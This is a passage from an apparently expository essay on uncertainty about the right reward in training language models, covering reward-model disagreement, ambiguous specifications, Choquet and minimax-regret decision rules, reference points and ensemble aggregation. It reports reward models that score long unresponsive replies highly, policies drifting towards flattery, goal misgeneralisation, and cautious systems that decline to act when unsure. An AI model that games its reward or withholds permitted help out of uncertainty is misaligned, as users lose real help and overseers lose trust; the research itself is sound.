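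The accuracy of reward models gives a rough idea of how much noise and disagreement there is. In *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), the largest reward model matched the human choice in 79.5 per cent of new comparisons between summaries and 71.5 per cent of those between assistant replies. The misses come from raters' mistakes, real disagreements and the model's own failures, and the accuracy figure doesn't show how many come from each.

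### Rewards that the data cannot separate

Skalse and colleagues ask what a learner could find out from unlimited data. They treat a source of data as a function that takes a reward and returns everything the learner would eventually observe. If two rewards give the same output, the learner can't distinguish them with any amount of data from that source. This ambiguity is harmless when both rewards lead to the same decision, such as the same best policy.

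Skalse and colleagues study an environment in which an agent moves between situations and earns a reward for each move, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Suppose someone assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to every situation s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting situation. Differences in total reward between trajectories with the same start stay the same, so comparing those trajectories cannot reveal the change. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of whole trajectories determine the reward except for changes of this kind with Φ equal for all starting situations, and except for the rewards for moves the agent can never make. Neither exception affects which policy is best while the environment stays the same.

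Demonstrations by an expert leave a more serious gap, because they reveal at most the average reward of each action over the situations it may lead to. Suppose an action leads to situation A or B with equal probability. Rewards of 2 and 2 average 2, and so do rewards of 10 and −6. If the action leads to A three times out of four after deployment, the first pair still averages 2 but the second averages 6. More generally, rewards of 2 + d and 2 − d average 2 before the change and 2 + d/2 after it, which could be any number because the demonstrations don't determine d. Skalse and colleagues prove that the new average is just as unconstrained for every action whose consequences change, as long as the reward may depend on where an action leads. A reward learned from perfect demonstrations may therefore provide no reliable information about those actions.

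Combining data with different gaps helps. Skalse and colleagues found that most data sources have similar gaps within one environment, so they suggest collecting data from several environments. In the running example, it would help to add prompts on which the user is mistaken.

### Reward models that agree until someone uses them

These theorems assume unlimited data on every possible comparison. Eisenstein and colleagues tested what happens with ordinary amounts of data. They trained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in a random seed, which set their initial parameters and the sample of text they learned from. They then turned each copy into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

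On new comparisons from the same source as the training data, the 25 reward models were about equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points on the two tasks that used human preferences. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time, at every model size. Near ties might explain some of this disagreement, but not why models from other pretraining runs gave the winning answer a significantly lower score than the model that had chosen it. Reinforcement learning against one of the models made their rankings of the policy's outputs diverge further.

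The preference data were consistent with several rewards, and a random seed determined which one each model learned. The ordinary accuracy test did not show this because it used the kind of answers on which those rewards agreed, while optimisation moved the policy towards answers on which they disagreed.

Disagreement between such models can also understate the ambiguity. Eisenstein and colleagues found long, unresponsive replies that every model scored highly. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains that combining reward models can remove their independent errors but not their shared ones, which are likely when the models all come from the same base model. A credal set made from such a group could therefore be narrow and still exclude the right reward. The 2023 models were small by current standards, though the gap between models with different seeds did not disappear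 in the larger ones.

### Rules that are vague or contradictory

Many developers also train models on a specification, a document that lists the principles a model should follow. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for requests that such documents do not settle. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that bring each pair into conflict. They selected a varied set of 300,000 from the over 410,000 requests this produced. Twelve models from four companies answered them, and the researchers scored each answer from 0 to 6 by how strongly it favoured each value. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

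Models from different companies may diverge because the companies want different things. A fairer test is to compare five OpenAI models with the specification they share. A majority vote of three language models decided whether each answer complied. All five OpenAI models failed to comply on 1.1 per cent of a random sample of requests, but on 5.1 per cent of requests where they had disagreed strongly. When requests were grouped more finely by level of disagreement, the rate rose from 0.7 per cent where they disagreed least to 9.7 per cent where they disagreed most.

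When five models give different answers and none is acceptable, the rules may be at fault. In one case, giving the user potentially risky information broke a safety principle, while refusing broke the principle of assuming good intentions. Other rules were vague. A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. One judge, o3, found that the answer complied because it contained no falsehoods, while another, Claude 4 Sonnet, found that the omissions violated the requirement of factual accuracy. Over 5,000 answers, the three judges had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

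We can infer little about ordinary use from these rates, because Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to provoke conflicts. The judges may also misread a clear rule, although the researchers checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to differences of interpretation.

A vague rule, like a gap in the data, is compatible with several rewards. With a vague rule, though, there may be no fact about which reward is right until the document's writers decide. Contradictory rules are compatible with no reward. A credal set over candidate rewards cannot represent this case, because it assumes that one of the candidates is right.

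### From feedback to a belief function

Feedback that rules out some candidates without deciding among the rest leads to a belief function. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) illustrates this with a die whose faces 1 and 2 are hidden. Each visible face has probability 1/6. The remaining 1/3 belongs to the set {1, 2}, and the observation doesn't show how to divide it between the two faces.

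The running example's capacity comes from raters in the same way. Suppose the developer has a long record of each rater's choices and draws one record at random:

| What the record shows | Share of raters | Candidates it fits |
|---|---|---|
| A preference for short answers | 1/3 | θ1 |
| A preference for answers that are both accurate and agreeable | 2/3 | θ2 and θ3 |

Each set of candidates has a mass, which is the probability of drawing a record that fits exactly the candidates in that set. The masses are 1/3 on {θ1} and 2/3 on {θ2, θ3}. Adding up the masses of the sets contained in an event gives that event's cautious capacity from the earlier sections.

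Any capacity ν built this way is supermodular, meaning that ν(A∪B) + ν(A∩B) ≥ ν(A) + ν(B) for any two events A and B. A set inside only one of the events adds its mass once to each side of the inequality, and a set inside both adds its mass twice to each side. A set inside A∪B but inside neither A nor B adds its mass only to the left side, and masses are never negative.

The milder capacity, with weights of 1/6 for θ2 and θ3, can also arise naturally. Suppose half of the undecided raters have compared an accurate answer with an agreeable one, and they split evenly between θ2 and θ3. The masses are then 1/3 on {θ1}, 1/6 on {θ2}, 1/6 on {θ3} and 1/3 on {θ2, θ3}, which give the milder capacity. Earlier, c looked like a free choice for the designer, but here it is half the share of the pool that has made this comparison.

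This construction makes no assumption about the raters who have not taken the test. The blunt policy f (3, 9, 0) beats the neutral policy g (3, 4, 4) only if c exceeds 8/27, which would require testing more than eight ninths of the undecided raters. That requirement is far too cautious if the developer chose the tested raters at random. If a little over 300 of them split evenly, f would beat g throughout the 95 per cent confidence interval for the accuracy share. The belief function is more suitable when the tested raters volunteered, or when they differ from the others in ways nobody has measured.

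It also needs feedback that rules out candidate rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, every choice is possible under every reward, so a single choice rules out nothing and its mass belongs on the set of all candidates. A long record can justify an approximate exclusion, but someone has to decide how small a probability counts as exclusion. For example, if a rater prefers long answers by one point, the probability that they choose the short answer in ten out of ten independent comparisons is about two in a million.

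Not all evidence takes this form. The earlier examples of the two pools of raters and the bare comparison of group sizes define credal sets that no supermodular capacity represents. Contradictory feedback may also fit no candidate. Because a capacity cannot give weight to the empty set, the developer then has to discard some feedback or conclude that the list of candidates is incomplete.

### When the right reward is not on the list

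A learning method is misspecified when none of the hypotheses it considers is true. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this is often the case, because people rarely follow the assumed model of choice exactly, and they leave the problem to future work. The hypotheses may also omit what raters value.

An obvious remedy is a catch-all hypothesis, which says that the right reward is something else. The contamination formula, met earlier as a way to distrust a best guess, can give it a probability ε:

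V(π) = (1 − ε) × (mean payoff of π) + ε × (worst payoff of π).

With an even split between θ2 and θ3, f has a mean of 4 and g has a mean of 11/3. If the worst case ranges only over the three listed candidates, it is 0 for f and 3 for g. The value of f is then 4(1 − ε), and that of g is 11/3 × (1 − ε) + 3ε, so the system prefers g whenever ε is greater than 0.1.

Now suppose the unlisted reward can assign any scores from 0 to 10. It could give every answer 0, so the worst payoff of every policy is 0. The formula becomes V(π) = (1 − ε) × (mean payoff of π), and f beats g for every ε below 1. A different lowest score L would add the same amount, εL, to every policy's value. Total ignorance about the missing reward therefore doesn't change which policy is chosen. If the scale has no lowest score, the formula gives every policy a value of minus infinity and cannot rank them.

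The same thing happens when a Choquet value replaces the mean. Under the cautious capacity, f is worth 1 − ε and g is worth 11/3 × (1 − ε), so g still ranks higher, and the catch-all leaves the amount of caution unchanged.

The unlisted reward can affect the decision only if the designer knows something about it. Suppose the designer is sure that pausing to ask a person would score 2 under any reward, listed or not. Asking then beats f when ε is above one half. But this assumes that nobody would penalise the delay, which is a substantive claim about rewards the designer has not thought of.

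Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Lars Peter Hansen, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci proposed a model that treats ambiguity and misspecification separately. The agent has a set Q of distributions that it takes seriously as hypotheses. It also considers distributions outside Q, at a cost that grows with their distance from it:

V(π) = the minimum, over all distributions P, of [mean payoff of π under P + λ × (distance from P to the nearest member of Q)].

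The size of Q represents ambiguity among the hypotheses, and λ represents confidence that one of them is right. A small λ represents a strong fear that all the hypotheses are wrong. As λ grows without limit, the rule approaches maxmin over Q. A common choice of distance from P to a hypothesis q is relative entropy, the sum of P(θ) × log(P(θ)/q(θ)) over the candidates. The value is then the minimum over q in Q of −λ × log(the average of e^(−payoff/λ) under q).

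In the running example, let Q contain every distribution with a third of the raters rewarding brevity. Add a policy k that scores 0 under brevity and 5.6 under each of the other candidates:

| Policy | Maxmin value over Q | Value with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| f (3, 9, 0) | 1 | 0.90 |
| g (3, 4, 4) | 3.67 | 3.66 |
| k (0, 5.6, 5.6) | 3.73 | 3.37 |

The ambiguity does not affect g or k, because their means do not depend on how the other two thirds divide. A maxmin system prefers k. With λ at 10, the system prefers g, because k would lose much more if brevity raters made up more than a third. A developer who worries that the deployed raters differ from the training pool has reason to want this behaviour.

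The model still does not solve the problem of a missing reward, because relative entropy is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to a candidate with zero probability under every member of Q. The agent can doubt its probabilities for the listed candidates, but it can consider another candidate only if that candidate is on the list and the agent knows what each policy would score under it, which leads back to the catch-all.

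### Whose uncertainty is it?

None of this implies that a trained network contains a capacity. Each of Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 reward models gave one definite score per answer, and the uncertainty became visible only when the researchers compared the models. Liu, Lu and Sun's confidence intervals likewise come from a statistician's analysis of the data, and the score does not include them. A deployed language model usually runs without its reward model, so it need not calculate a reward at all.

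A designer can build a network that outputs this kind of uncertainty. Manchingal trains networks to predict a belief function over sets of classes, and adapts the language model Llama 2 to predict one over possible next tokens. Ten classes have 1,013 sets with more than one member, so the method keeps only some of them, such as 20. These networks learn from examples labelled with the right answer. Developers have no comparable collection of cases labelled with the right reward, so extending the method to candidate rewards would require more than changing the output layer.

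An observer could instead use Schmeidler's theorem to ascribe a capacity to the system from its choices. The theorem assumes a complete and consistent ranking of all options, but real tests yield a limited number of noisy choices. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) models an agent with ordinary probabilities that usually, but not always, picks the option with the highest expected utility. At realistic sample sizes, the choices were enough to estimate how reliably the agent maximised, but revealed little about its probabilities and utilities, since a change in one could offset a change in the other. Replacing some choices with ones that had known odds narrowed the estimates of utility by less than 1 per cent. A capacity has more free parameters than a probability, so it would probably be even harder to recover.

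### Language models and Ellsberg's urns

Several researchers have given language models Ellsberg's choices anyway. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) used his two-urn problem, in which one urn has equal numbers of red and black balls and the other has an unknown mixture. The question is which urn a person would choose for a bet on red, and then for a bet on black. The ambiguity-averse answer is the known urn both times, and no single probability fits it, as with the usual choices for the 90-ball urn. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each gave this answer in all 100 runs.

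People are less uniform. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) found that the fit of expected utility and its rivals varied considerably from person to person. The models may simply have absorbed the usual answer to a famous puzzle. For choices with known odds, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) similarly suggests that models acquire human patterns of choice from language itself. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes larger models' preferences more human-like. Neither explanation requires the model to represent its own ignorance.

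*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller open models and varied the stakes. Most chose the known urn nearly every time. One of these, Qwen3-4B, had weighed known odds almost exactly in proportion and valued money almost linearly when it reasoned before answering. Combined with its preference for the known urn, this fits a Choquet agent with a linear utility function. But in the published sample prompt only red wins, so a model with ordinary probabilities would also choose the known urn if it expected few red balls in the unknown one. Another model seemed neutral, but its choices mostly followed the order of the options.

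Even a clean Ellsberg result would not establish a supermodular capacity. Epstein's first example produces the typical choices without one, and neither of these experiments tested for a preference for hedges. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, gave people a problem very close to Ellsberg's. They made much the same choices as people usually make in Ellsberg's problem, even though none of the classical models of ambiguity aversion can explain those choices in the new one.

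Language models may also lack a stable ranking to represent. The forum post *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes 25,920 calls to four more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The models tended to choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one. If a model puts a lower price on the gamble it chose than on the one it rejected, no single value function accounts for both answers, whether it uses a probability, a credal set or a capacity. The odds in that experiment were known, so the inconsistency arises even without ambiguity.

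All these tests used money and stated gambles. A more relevant test would give a model a task in which accuracy and agreement conflict for the first time, and let it choose between a blunt answer, a flattering one and a hedge between them. If the model chose the hedge, the tester would still need to vary the evidence about what raters want, to see whether the model was responding to ambiguity or just tends to give moderate answers. A response to ambiguity should fade once the evidence made clear what raters want, but a habit would persist.

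## What counts as the cautious choice if candidate rewards share no common scale?

A maxmin or Choquet system has to compare payoffs across candidate rewards. To find the worst case for the blunt policy f, it has to rank f's payoff of 0 under agreement (θ3) below its 3 under brevity (θ1) and its 9 under accuracy (θ2). These payoffs can be ranked in the running example because it stipulates a common scale, but training on comparisons between outputs doesn't supply one.

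### A constant that no comparison reveals

Adding a constant to every score leaves the Bradley–Terry model's predictions unchanged, and Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the constant can vary from prompt to prompt. Averaged over prompts, these constants add the same number to every policy's payoff under a candidate reward. More data will not remove that number, since *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated reward converges to the real one only up to an additive constant.

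The constant doesn't affect the choices of a system with one reward, but it can change them when there are several candidates. Suppose a second developer fits the same data and gets scores for θ3 that are all 10 points higher. Both versions predict that raters will make the same choices.

| Policy | θ1 | θ2 | θ3 | Mean with an even split | Choquet value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f (blunt) | 3 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
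| g (neutral) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| f with 10 added to θ3 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 7.33 | 7 |
| g with 10 added to θ3 | 3 | 4 | 14 | 7 | 3.67 |

The mean of f is 0.33 higher than that of g in both versions. With the cautious capacity, g has the higher Choquet value in the first version and f has the higher one in the second. In the second version, f is worth 3 + 6 × 2/3 + 1 × 0 = 7, because θ3 has changed from f's worst case to its best. The value of g stays at 3.67, since its extra ten points depend on θ3 alone, which has no weight by itself. The maxmin rule gives the same figures.

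Any added constant above 4 reverses the ranking. Adding a constant to θ1 doesn't change the ranking, because θ1's probability is known, and neither does adding the same constant to both θ2 and θ3. Only the difference between the constants added to θ2 and θ3 matters, and no comparison between outputs can reveal it. Schmeidler's theorem doesn't supply it either, because it assumes the same zero and unit in every state.

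Eisenstein and colleagues note that ratings of individual answers, such as scores for factual accuracy, do not have this freedom. Such ratings would help here only if raters who want accuracy and raters who want agreement meant the same thing by a three out of five.

The unit of reward is also uncertain. Suppose accuracy raters pick the accurate answer 73 per cent of the time (log odds of about 1), and agreement raters pick the agreeable answer 95 per cent of the time (log odds of about 3). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the second difference in reward is about three times as large as the first. But the accuracy raters may care just as much and have been less attentive.

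To convert choices into rewards, a developer has to assume how noisy the choices are. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) describes a comparison method for robot control that multiplies the difference in reward by a number chosen manually: 0.5 for tasks with a robotic hand, 10 for swinging up a pole on a cart, and 3 for the other tasks. Log odds of 3 would correspond to a reward difference of 6 with a multiplier of 0.5, 0.3 with a multiplier of 10, and 1 with a multiplier of 3.

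An expected utility maximiser also needs the right unit. If every payoff under θ3 is multiplied by more than 1.25, g has the higher even-split mean instead of f. The added constant is a problem only for pessimists.

### Choosing a reference point

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem in *Inverse Reward Design* while building a cautious robot. The robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted in the training environment. In the test world, the designer trains the robot on grass and dirt and forgets that lava exists. Any penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot considers many penalties possible. It samples several reward functions from its posterior distribution and picks the path with the highest worst-case reward across them.

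Their appendix shows how this plan can go wrong. Take any two actions and shift the scale so that the second scores zero under every sampled reward. The robot will then choose the second action unless every sampled reward favours the first. In the running example, measuring everything relative to g gives f the scores 0, 5 and −4. Its worst score is −4, so g wins. Measuring everything relative to f gives g the scores 0, −5 and 4, so f wins. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that "rewards need a reference point", and tried three:

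- **The starting state.** The robot scores a path relative to where it begins, so it tends to stay put when it is very unsure.
- **The training average.** The robot scores a path relative to the features it would typically have encountered in training, so it falls back on familiar behaviour.
- **The available alternatives.** For each sampled reward, the robot subtracts the logarithm of the sum of e^(reward) over all possible paths. With a finite list of options, this figure is close to the best reward on offer when one option is far ahead. For the payoffs of 9, 4 and 0 that the three policies earn under θ2, it is 9.01.

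The training average did best in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attributed this to the similarity between their training and test worlds, which usually let the robot find a path much like those it knew. They expected the best choice to vary with the situation. Results depended even more on whether the robot took the worst case separately at each step or once for the whole path. Taking it at each step was more robust, perhaps because a single sampled reward then needed to get only one type of terrain right. In the main experiment, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when it could not detect lava directly. Both robots did worse when the designer defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier.

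Later work has mostly kept a reference point. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) still lists comparison with baseline features as an option. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zhan, Uehara and colleagues subtract the average reward of a reference set of behaviour from each policy's reward, because preference comparisons reveal only differences in reward. They then choose the policy with the best worst case, and they recommend drawing the reference set from the data. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) measures worst-case reward relative to the outputs of the model before training. If only one reward is possible, subtracting the reference shifts every policy's score by the same constant, so the reference point affects the choice only when the reward is uncertain.

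A reference point can also shape what a model learns. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the expected reward of a baseline policy. Simplifying the resulting worst-case problem turns the baseline into a separate term in the training objective, which pushes the model to imitate the baseline's answers. In the paper's experiments, these are the answers raters preferred in the training data.

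Eisenstein and colleagues' remedy also sets a reference point, though a less obvious one. They add a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero. This puts the zero for each prompt near the average score of the answers raters happened to see.

### Regret in place of value

Minimax regret compares each policy with the best available alternative, so it doesn't require choosing a fixed reference point. Savage described the criterion in the 1950s without endorsing it. Here, a policy's regret under a distribution P is the highest mean payoff of any available policy under P, minus the policy's own mean payoff under P. The system picks the policy whose largest regret over the credal set is smallest.

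Suppose f and g are the only options, and let p again be the share of raters who reward accuracy.

- The regret of f is largest at p = 0, where f averages 1 and g averages 3.67. It is 2.67.
- The regret of g is largest at p = 2/3, where g averages 3.67 and f averages 7. It is 3.33.

Minimax regret therefore picks f. Adding 10 to every payoff under θ3 doesn't change this choice, because regret depends only on differences between policies under the same distribution. Rescaling can change it, however. If every payoff under θ3 doubles, f's largest regret rises to 5.33 while g's stays at 3.33, so the system picks g.

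Minimax regret gains this immunity to constants but loses ambiguity aversion. With two options, it chooses as an expected utility maximiser who assumed an even split would. The gap between the two means is linear in p and the range of p is centred on 1/3, so the option with the larger possible advantage is also ahead at the midpoint. With Ellsberg's urn, the largest regret is $33.33 for every bet when bet I is compared with bet II and bet III with bet IV. An agent that minimises regret is therefore indifferent within each pair and has no reason to make the choices that motivated the theory of ambiguity aversion.

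With more options, the choice can depend on policies that the system does not select. If the flattering policy h (3, 0, 9) becomes available, the highest mean at p = 0 rises to 7. The largest regret is then 6 for both f and h but still 3.33 for g, so the system switches from f to g. A Choquet or maxmin system would not switch, because it values each policy separately. If the system can randomise, the best it can do is toss a fair coin between f and h, which lowers the largest regret to 3.

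Minimax regret can also favour policies with extreme scores. We can add a policy of shameless flattery that scores 0 under brevity, 0 under accuracy and 30 under agreement. If every undecided rater wants agreement, it averages 20, so any other policy could have a large regret. The largest regrets are now 19 for f, 16.33 for g, 13 for h and 7 for shameless flattery, which the system therefore chooses. A maxmin system would reject it because its lowest mean is 0. This is a serious weakness of minimax regret if the 30 is an error in the candidate reward, and Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models did give high scores to some useless replies. An expected utility maximiser with an even split would make the same mistake, since shameless flattery has a mean of 10.

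### How minimax regret has performed

In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) applied minimax regret to planning problems in which the rewards are known only to lie between upper and lower bounds. They object that maxmin optimises against the worst possible reward, even if no policy could do well under it. Minimax regret penalises a policy under a given reward only if another policy would do better under that reward.

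They used regret to choose questions for the user, each about whether the reward for an action in a given state is at least some amount. Their most successful strategy was to ask about rewards that are both uncertain and important to either the current policy or the policy that could outperform it by the most.

They tested it on 20 random problems, each with 10 states, 5 actions and 50 unknown rewards. On average, the system found a policy it could prove optimal after fewer than 100 questions, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. The reward intervals still had 67.8 per cent of their original total length. Another strategy, which always asked about the widest interval, cut this to 15.6 per cent but reduced regret more slowly. The regret-based questions even led to better worst-case values than the maxmin methods did, except at the very beginning.

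A larger test, on allocating computing resources to two servers, had 900 state-action pairs. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered 12 per cent of the pairs. The corresponding maxmin method's questions covered 68 per cent.

These questions assume a scale. Regan and Boutilier suggest replacing each with a standard gamble, in which the user compares a sure outcome with a lottery that has known odds. The answers can determine the size of the differences within one person's reward, which ordinary comparisons can do only with an assumption about noise. But they cannot show that the gap between the best and worst outcomes matters equally to two people. A developer could rescale each candidate reward so that its worst policy scores 0 and its best scores 1, but the result again depends on the list of policies. With f, g and h available, θ2 and θ3 both have a range of 9, so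 rescaling does not change their relative size. With only f and g, their ranges are 5 and 4, so rescaling makes the ranges equal and minimax regret no longer favours either policy.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used regret to choose training situations in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They studied agents that stay competent in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. In one of their three simulated worlds, a mouse gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner during training, so the mouse may learn to go to that corner rather than to the cheese.

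They prove that if mazes that distinguish the two goals are rare enough, a mouse that always goes to the corner can come within a small margin ε of the best average return in training. But any policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best return on every distribution of mazes. An adversary that searches for high-regret mazes will keep moving the cheese until the mouse learns to go to it.

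The experiments varied the share of distinguishing layouts from 0.001 per cent to 10 per cent. With ordinary random sampling, agents learned the wrong goal until the share reached about 10 per cent in two of the worlds and 1 per cent in the third. In the corner world, every regret-based method succeeded at 1 per cent. The most flexible method, when given exact regrets, was robust in all three worlds at every share tested. When it estimated regret from experience, it did worse than random sampling in the most complex world, because the agent seldom achieved a high return there by chance, so the method underestimated the return it could achieve.

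Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that looked for low return instead of high regret. In the corner world, about 80 per cent of the mazes it selected were impossible, compared with at most 18 per cent of those the maze generators produced. The agents did badly even on ordinary mazes. An impossible maze affects this kind of training much as a low constant affects a maxmin system. In both, all the caution goes to a case where no policy can improve the result.

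However, the theorem relies on two conditions that don't hold for candidate rewards. The mouse can see which maze it is in, so a perfect policy has no regret in any maze. A system that cannot observe which candidate is right has to accept some regret, such as the 3 points that remain after the coin toss. The experiments also supply the correct reward in every maze, including the rare ones, whereas a system with candidate rewards is uncertain which reward is correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

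Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) treat the reward as uncertain in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For each prompt, they allow the true scores to differ from the learned ones by a total of up to δ. Maximising the worst-case value then amounts to maximising the learned score minus δ times the probability of the policy's most likely answer. This penalty does not depend on that answer's learned score.

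If three answers have learned scores of 3, 2 and 0, and δ is 2, the worst-case value is highest when the policy splits evenly between the top two answers. Worst-case regret is lowest when the policy gives the highest-scoring answer 75 per cent of the probability and the next one 25 per cent. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned scores rank the answers correctly, minimising worst-case regret always yields at least as much true reward as maximising worst-case value.

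They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, against one reward model and evaluated it with another, averaging over five runs. The figures are the highest improvements over the initial model at any point in training:

| Training method | Peak improvement |
|---|---|
| Regret, with a smoothed correction and a δ that grows as the policy changes | 1.43 |
| GRPO, a standard method with no allowance for uncertainty | 1.27 |
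| PPO, an older standard method | 1.20 |
| Regret, with the correction on a single answer | 1.17 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

The worst-case value method did much worse than the methods that ignored uncertainty. The simpler regret method also did worse than both standard methods, so the gain came from smoothing and a changing δ as well as from the switch to regret. The researchers tuned their settings with the same reward model that evaluated the answers, and no people judged them. The experiment is good evidence that worst-case value can be too pessimistic, but weaker evidence that minimax regret is the best replacement.

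### Doing nothing as the reference point

Doing nothing seems a natural reference point for a cautious system, since it leaves the user no worse off than having no system. Suppose declining to answer scores 1 under brevity and 2 under each of the other candidates. Relative to declining, f scores 2, 7 and −2. Its lowest mean is −0.67, at p = 0, so a system with only f available would decline, even though f would gain 2.33 points on average with an even split. The flattering policy h has the same problem at the other extreme of p. But a coin toss between f and h gains 2.33 for every p, so a system that can randomise would act.

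If the system can randomise over a finite list of policies, then by the minimax theorem declining is a best choice exactly when the credal set contains at least one distribution under which no active policy has a higher mean. Suppose declining scores 1, 6 and 6. Its mean is 4.33 for every p, while at p = 1/3 none of f, g and h has a mean above 4. The system therefore declines, although f or h would do considerably better if the undecided raters leaned heavily one way. Enlarging the credal set can only make declining more likely, since it adds distributions under which declining might be best.

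Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard staying put as desirable when the robot has little idea what its designer wants. They concede that the same caution would make it avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava, and they expect that asking the designer further questions will be essential. Their defence of staying put works best when little is lost by waiting and someone is there to answer.

It works badly when inaction is itself harmful. Suppose agreement raters hate refusals, so that declining scores −20 under θ3, while its scores of 1 and 2 under the other candidates stay the same. The policies f and g have not changed, but the pessimistic choice between them has:

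| Reference point | Lowest mean gain of f | Lowest mean gain of g | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining, scored 1, 2, 2 | −0.67 | 2 | g |
| Declining, scored 1, 2, −20 | 5.33 | 2 | f |

The system now picks the policy that agreement raters like least because they would hate a refusal. Compared with a refusal, both policies look like large gains under θ3, so the accuracy raters' reward determines the worst case instead. Comparisons that included refusals would reveal the problem by showing how far declining falls below the other policies under each candidate. The designer could then choose a different reference point.

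One answer to this difficulty is to replace inaction as the reference point with behaviour that already works, such as the preferred answers that Liu, Lu and colleagues used. Their theory requires the data to cover the baseline well, which is realistic for answers that raters have compared. A system with this reference point will not stop answering merely because it is uncertain, but what counts as cautious then depends on what the raters preferred. If raters in the training data mostly preferred flattery, the reference policy is h. Relative to h, the lowest mean gain is −6 for f, −3.33 for g and −3 for the coin toss, so the cautious choice is to keep flattering.

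## Do existing methods for uncertain reward models already use such capacities?

A developer who distrusts a single reward model can train an ensemble of several and combine their scores. Each model is then a candidate reward, and the rule for combining the scores determines how cautious the system is. Some common rules are Choquet integrals of a supermodular capacity, although their inventors seldom describe them that way. Others, including the popular variance penalty, are not Choquet integrals. All of these rules except the plain average need scores with a common zero, which comparisons do not supply.

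### Five rules and three tests

Suppose ten reward models score the same answer. Eight give it 10 and two give it 0. Hahami and colleagues use an ensemble that splits eight to two in this way to compare rules. Three properties help to classify them:

- **Monotonicity.** If every model scores one answer at least as high as another, the combined score is at least as high too.
- **Comonotonic additivity.** If two sets of scores never rank a pair of models in opposite orders, the combined score of their sum is the sum of their combined scores.
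- **Scaling.** Doubling every score doubles the combined score.

A rule with the first two properties that also leaves a unanimous score unchanged is a Choquet integral. Liu, Mao and Wang (2024), in *Quantiles under ambiguity and risk sharing*, trace this use of comonotonic additivity to Schmeidler's 1986 paper. Scaling follows from additivity, because doubling a set of scores means adding it to itself. Finding a violation of scaling is therefore a quick way to show that a rule is not a Choquet integral.

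| Rule | Combined score | After doubling every score | Monotone | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8 | 16 | yes | each group's share of the models |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 for every group short of all ten |
| Average of the worst 40% | 5 | 10 | yes | max(0, (share − 0.6)/0.4) |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 6.4 | 9.6 | no | none |
| Entropic rule with β = 5 | 5.9 | 7.7 | yes | none |

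The first three rules pass every test. The mean of a sum is always the sum of the means. If two sets of scores are comonotonic, some model gives the lowest score in both, so the minimums add up. The same four models can make up the worst 40 per cent in both sets, so those averages add up too.

The variance penalty fails the scaling test because doubling the scores doubles their mean but quadruples their variance. It also fails monotonicity. Suppose two models both score one answer 0, while the first model scores another answer 0 and the second scores it 10. Both models score the second answer at least as high as the first. With a penalty of 0.5 times the variance, the second answer's combined score is 5 − 0.5 × 25 = −7.5, while the first answer's is 0. The same failure occurs for any positive weight λ on the variance, because scores of 0 and x combine to less than 0 whenever x is greater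 than 2/λ.

### The average of the worst scores

The third rule comes from finance, where it goes by the name of conditional value at risk (CVaR) or expected shortfall. It averages the worst fraction α of the outcomes. (This α is unrelated to the pessimism weight in the α-maxmin rule.) In the example, the lowest four scores are 0, 0, 10 and 10, which average 5. If P(A) is the share of the models in group A, the capacity behind the rule is

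ν(A) = max(0, (P(A) − 1 + α)/α).

With α = 0.4, the eight models that score 10 together have a weight of (0.8 − 0.6)/0.4 = 0.5, so the Choquet value is 0 + 10 × 0.5 = 5. Any set of six or fewer models has zero weight.

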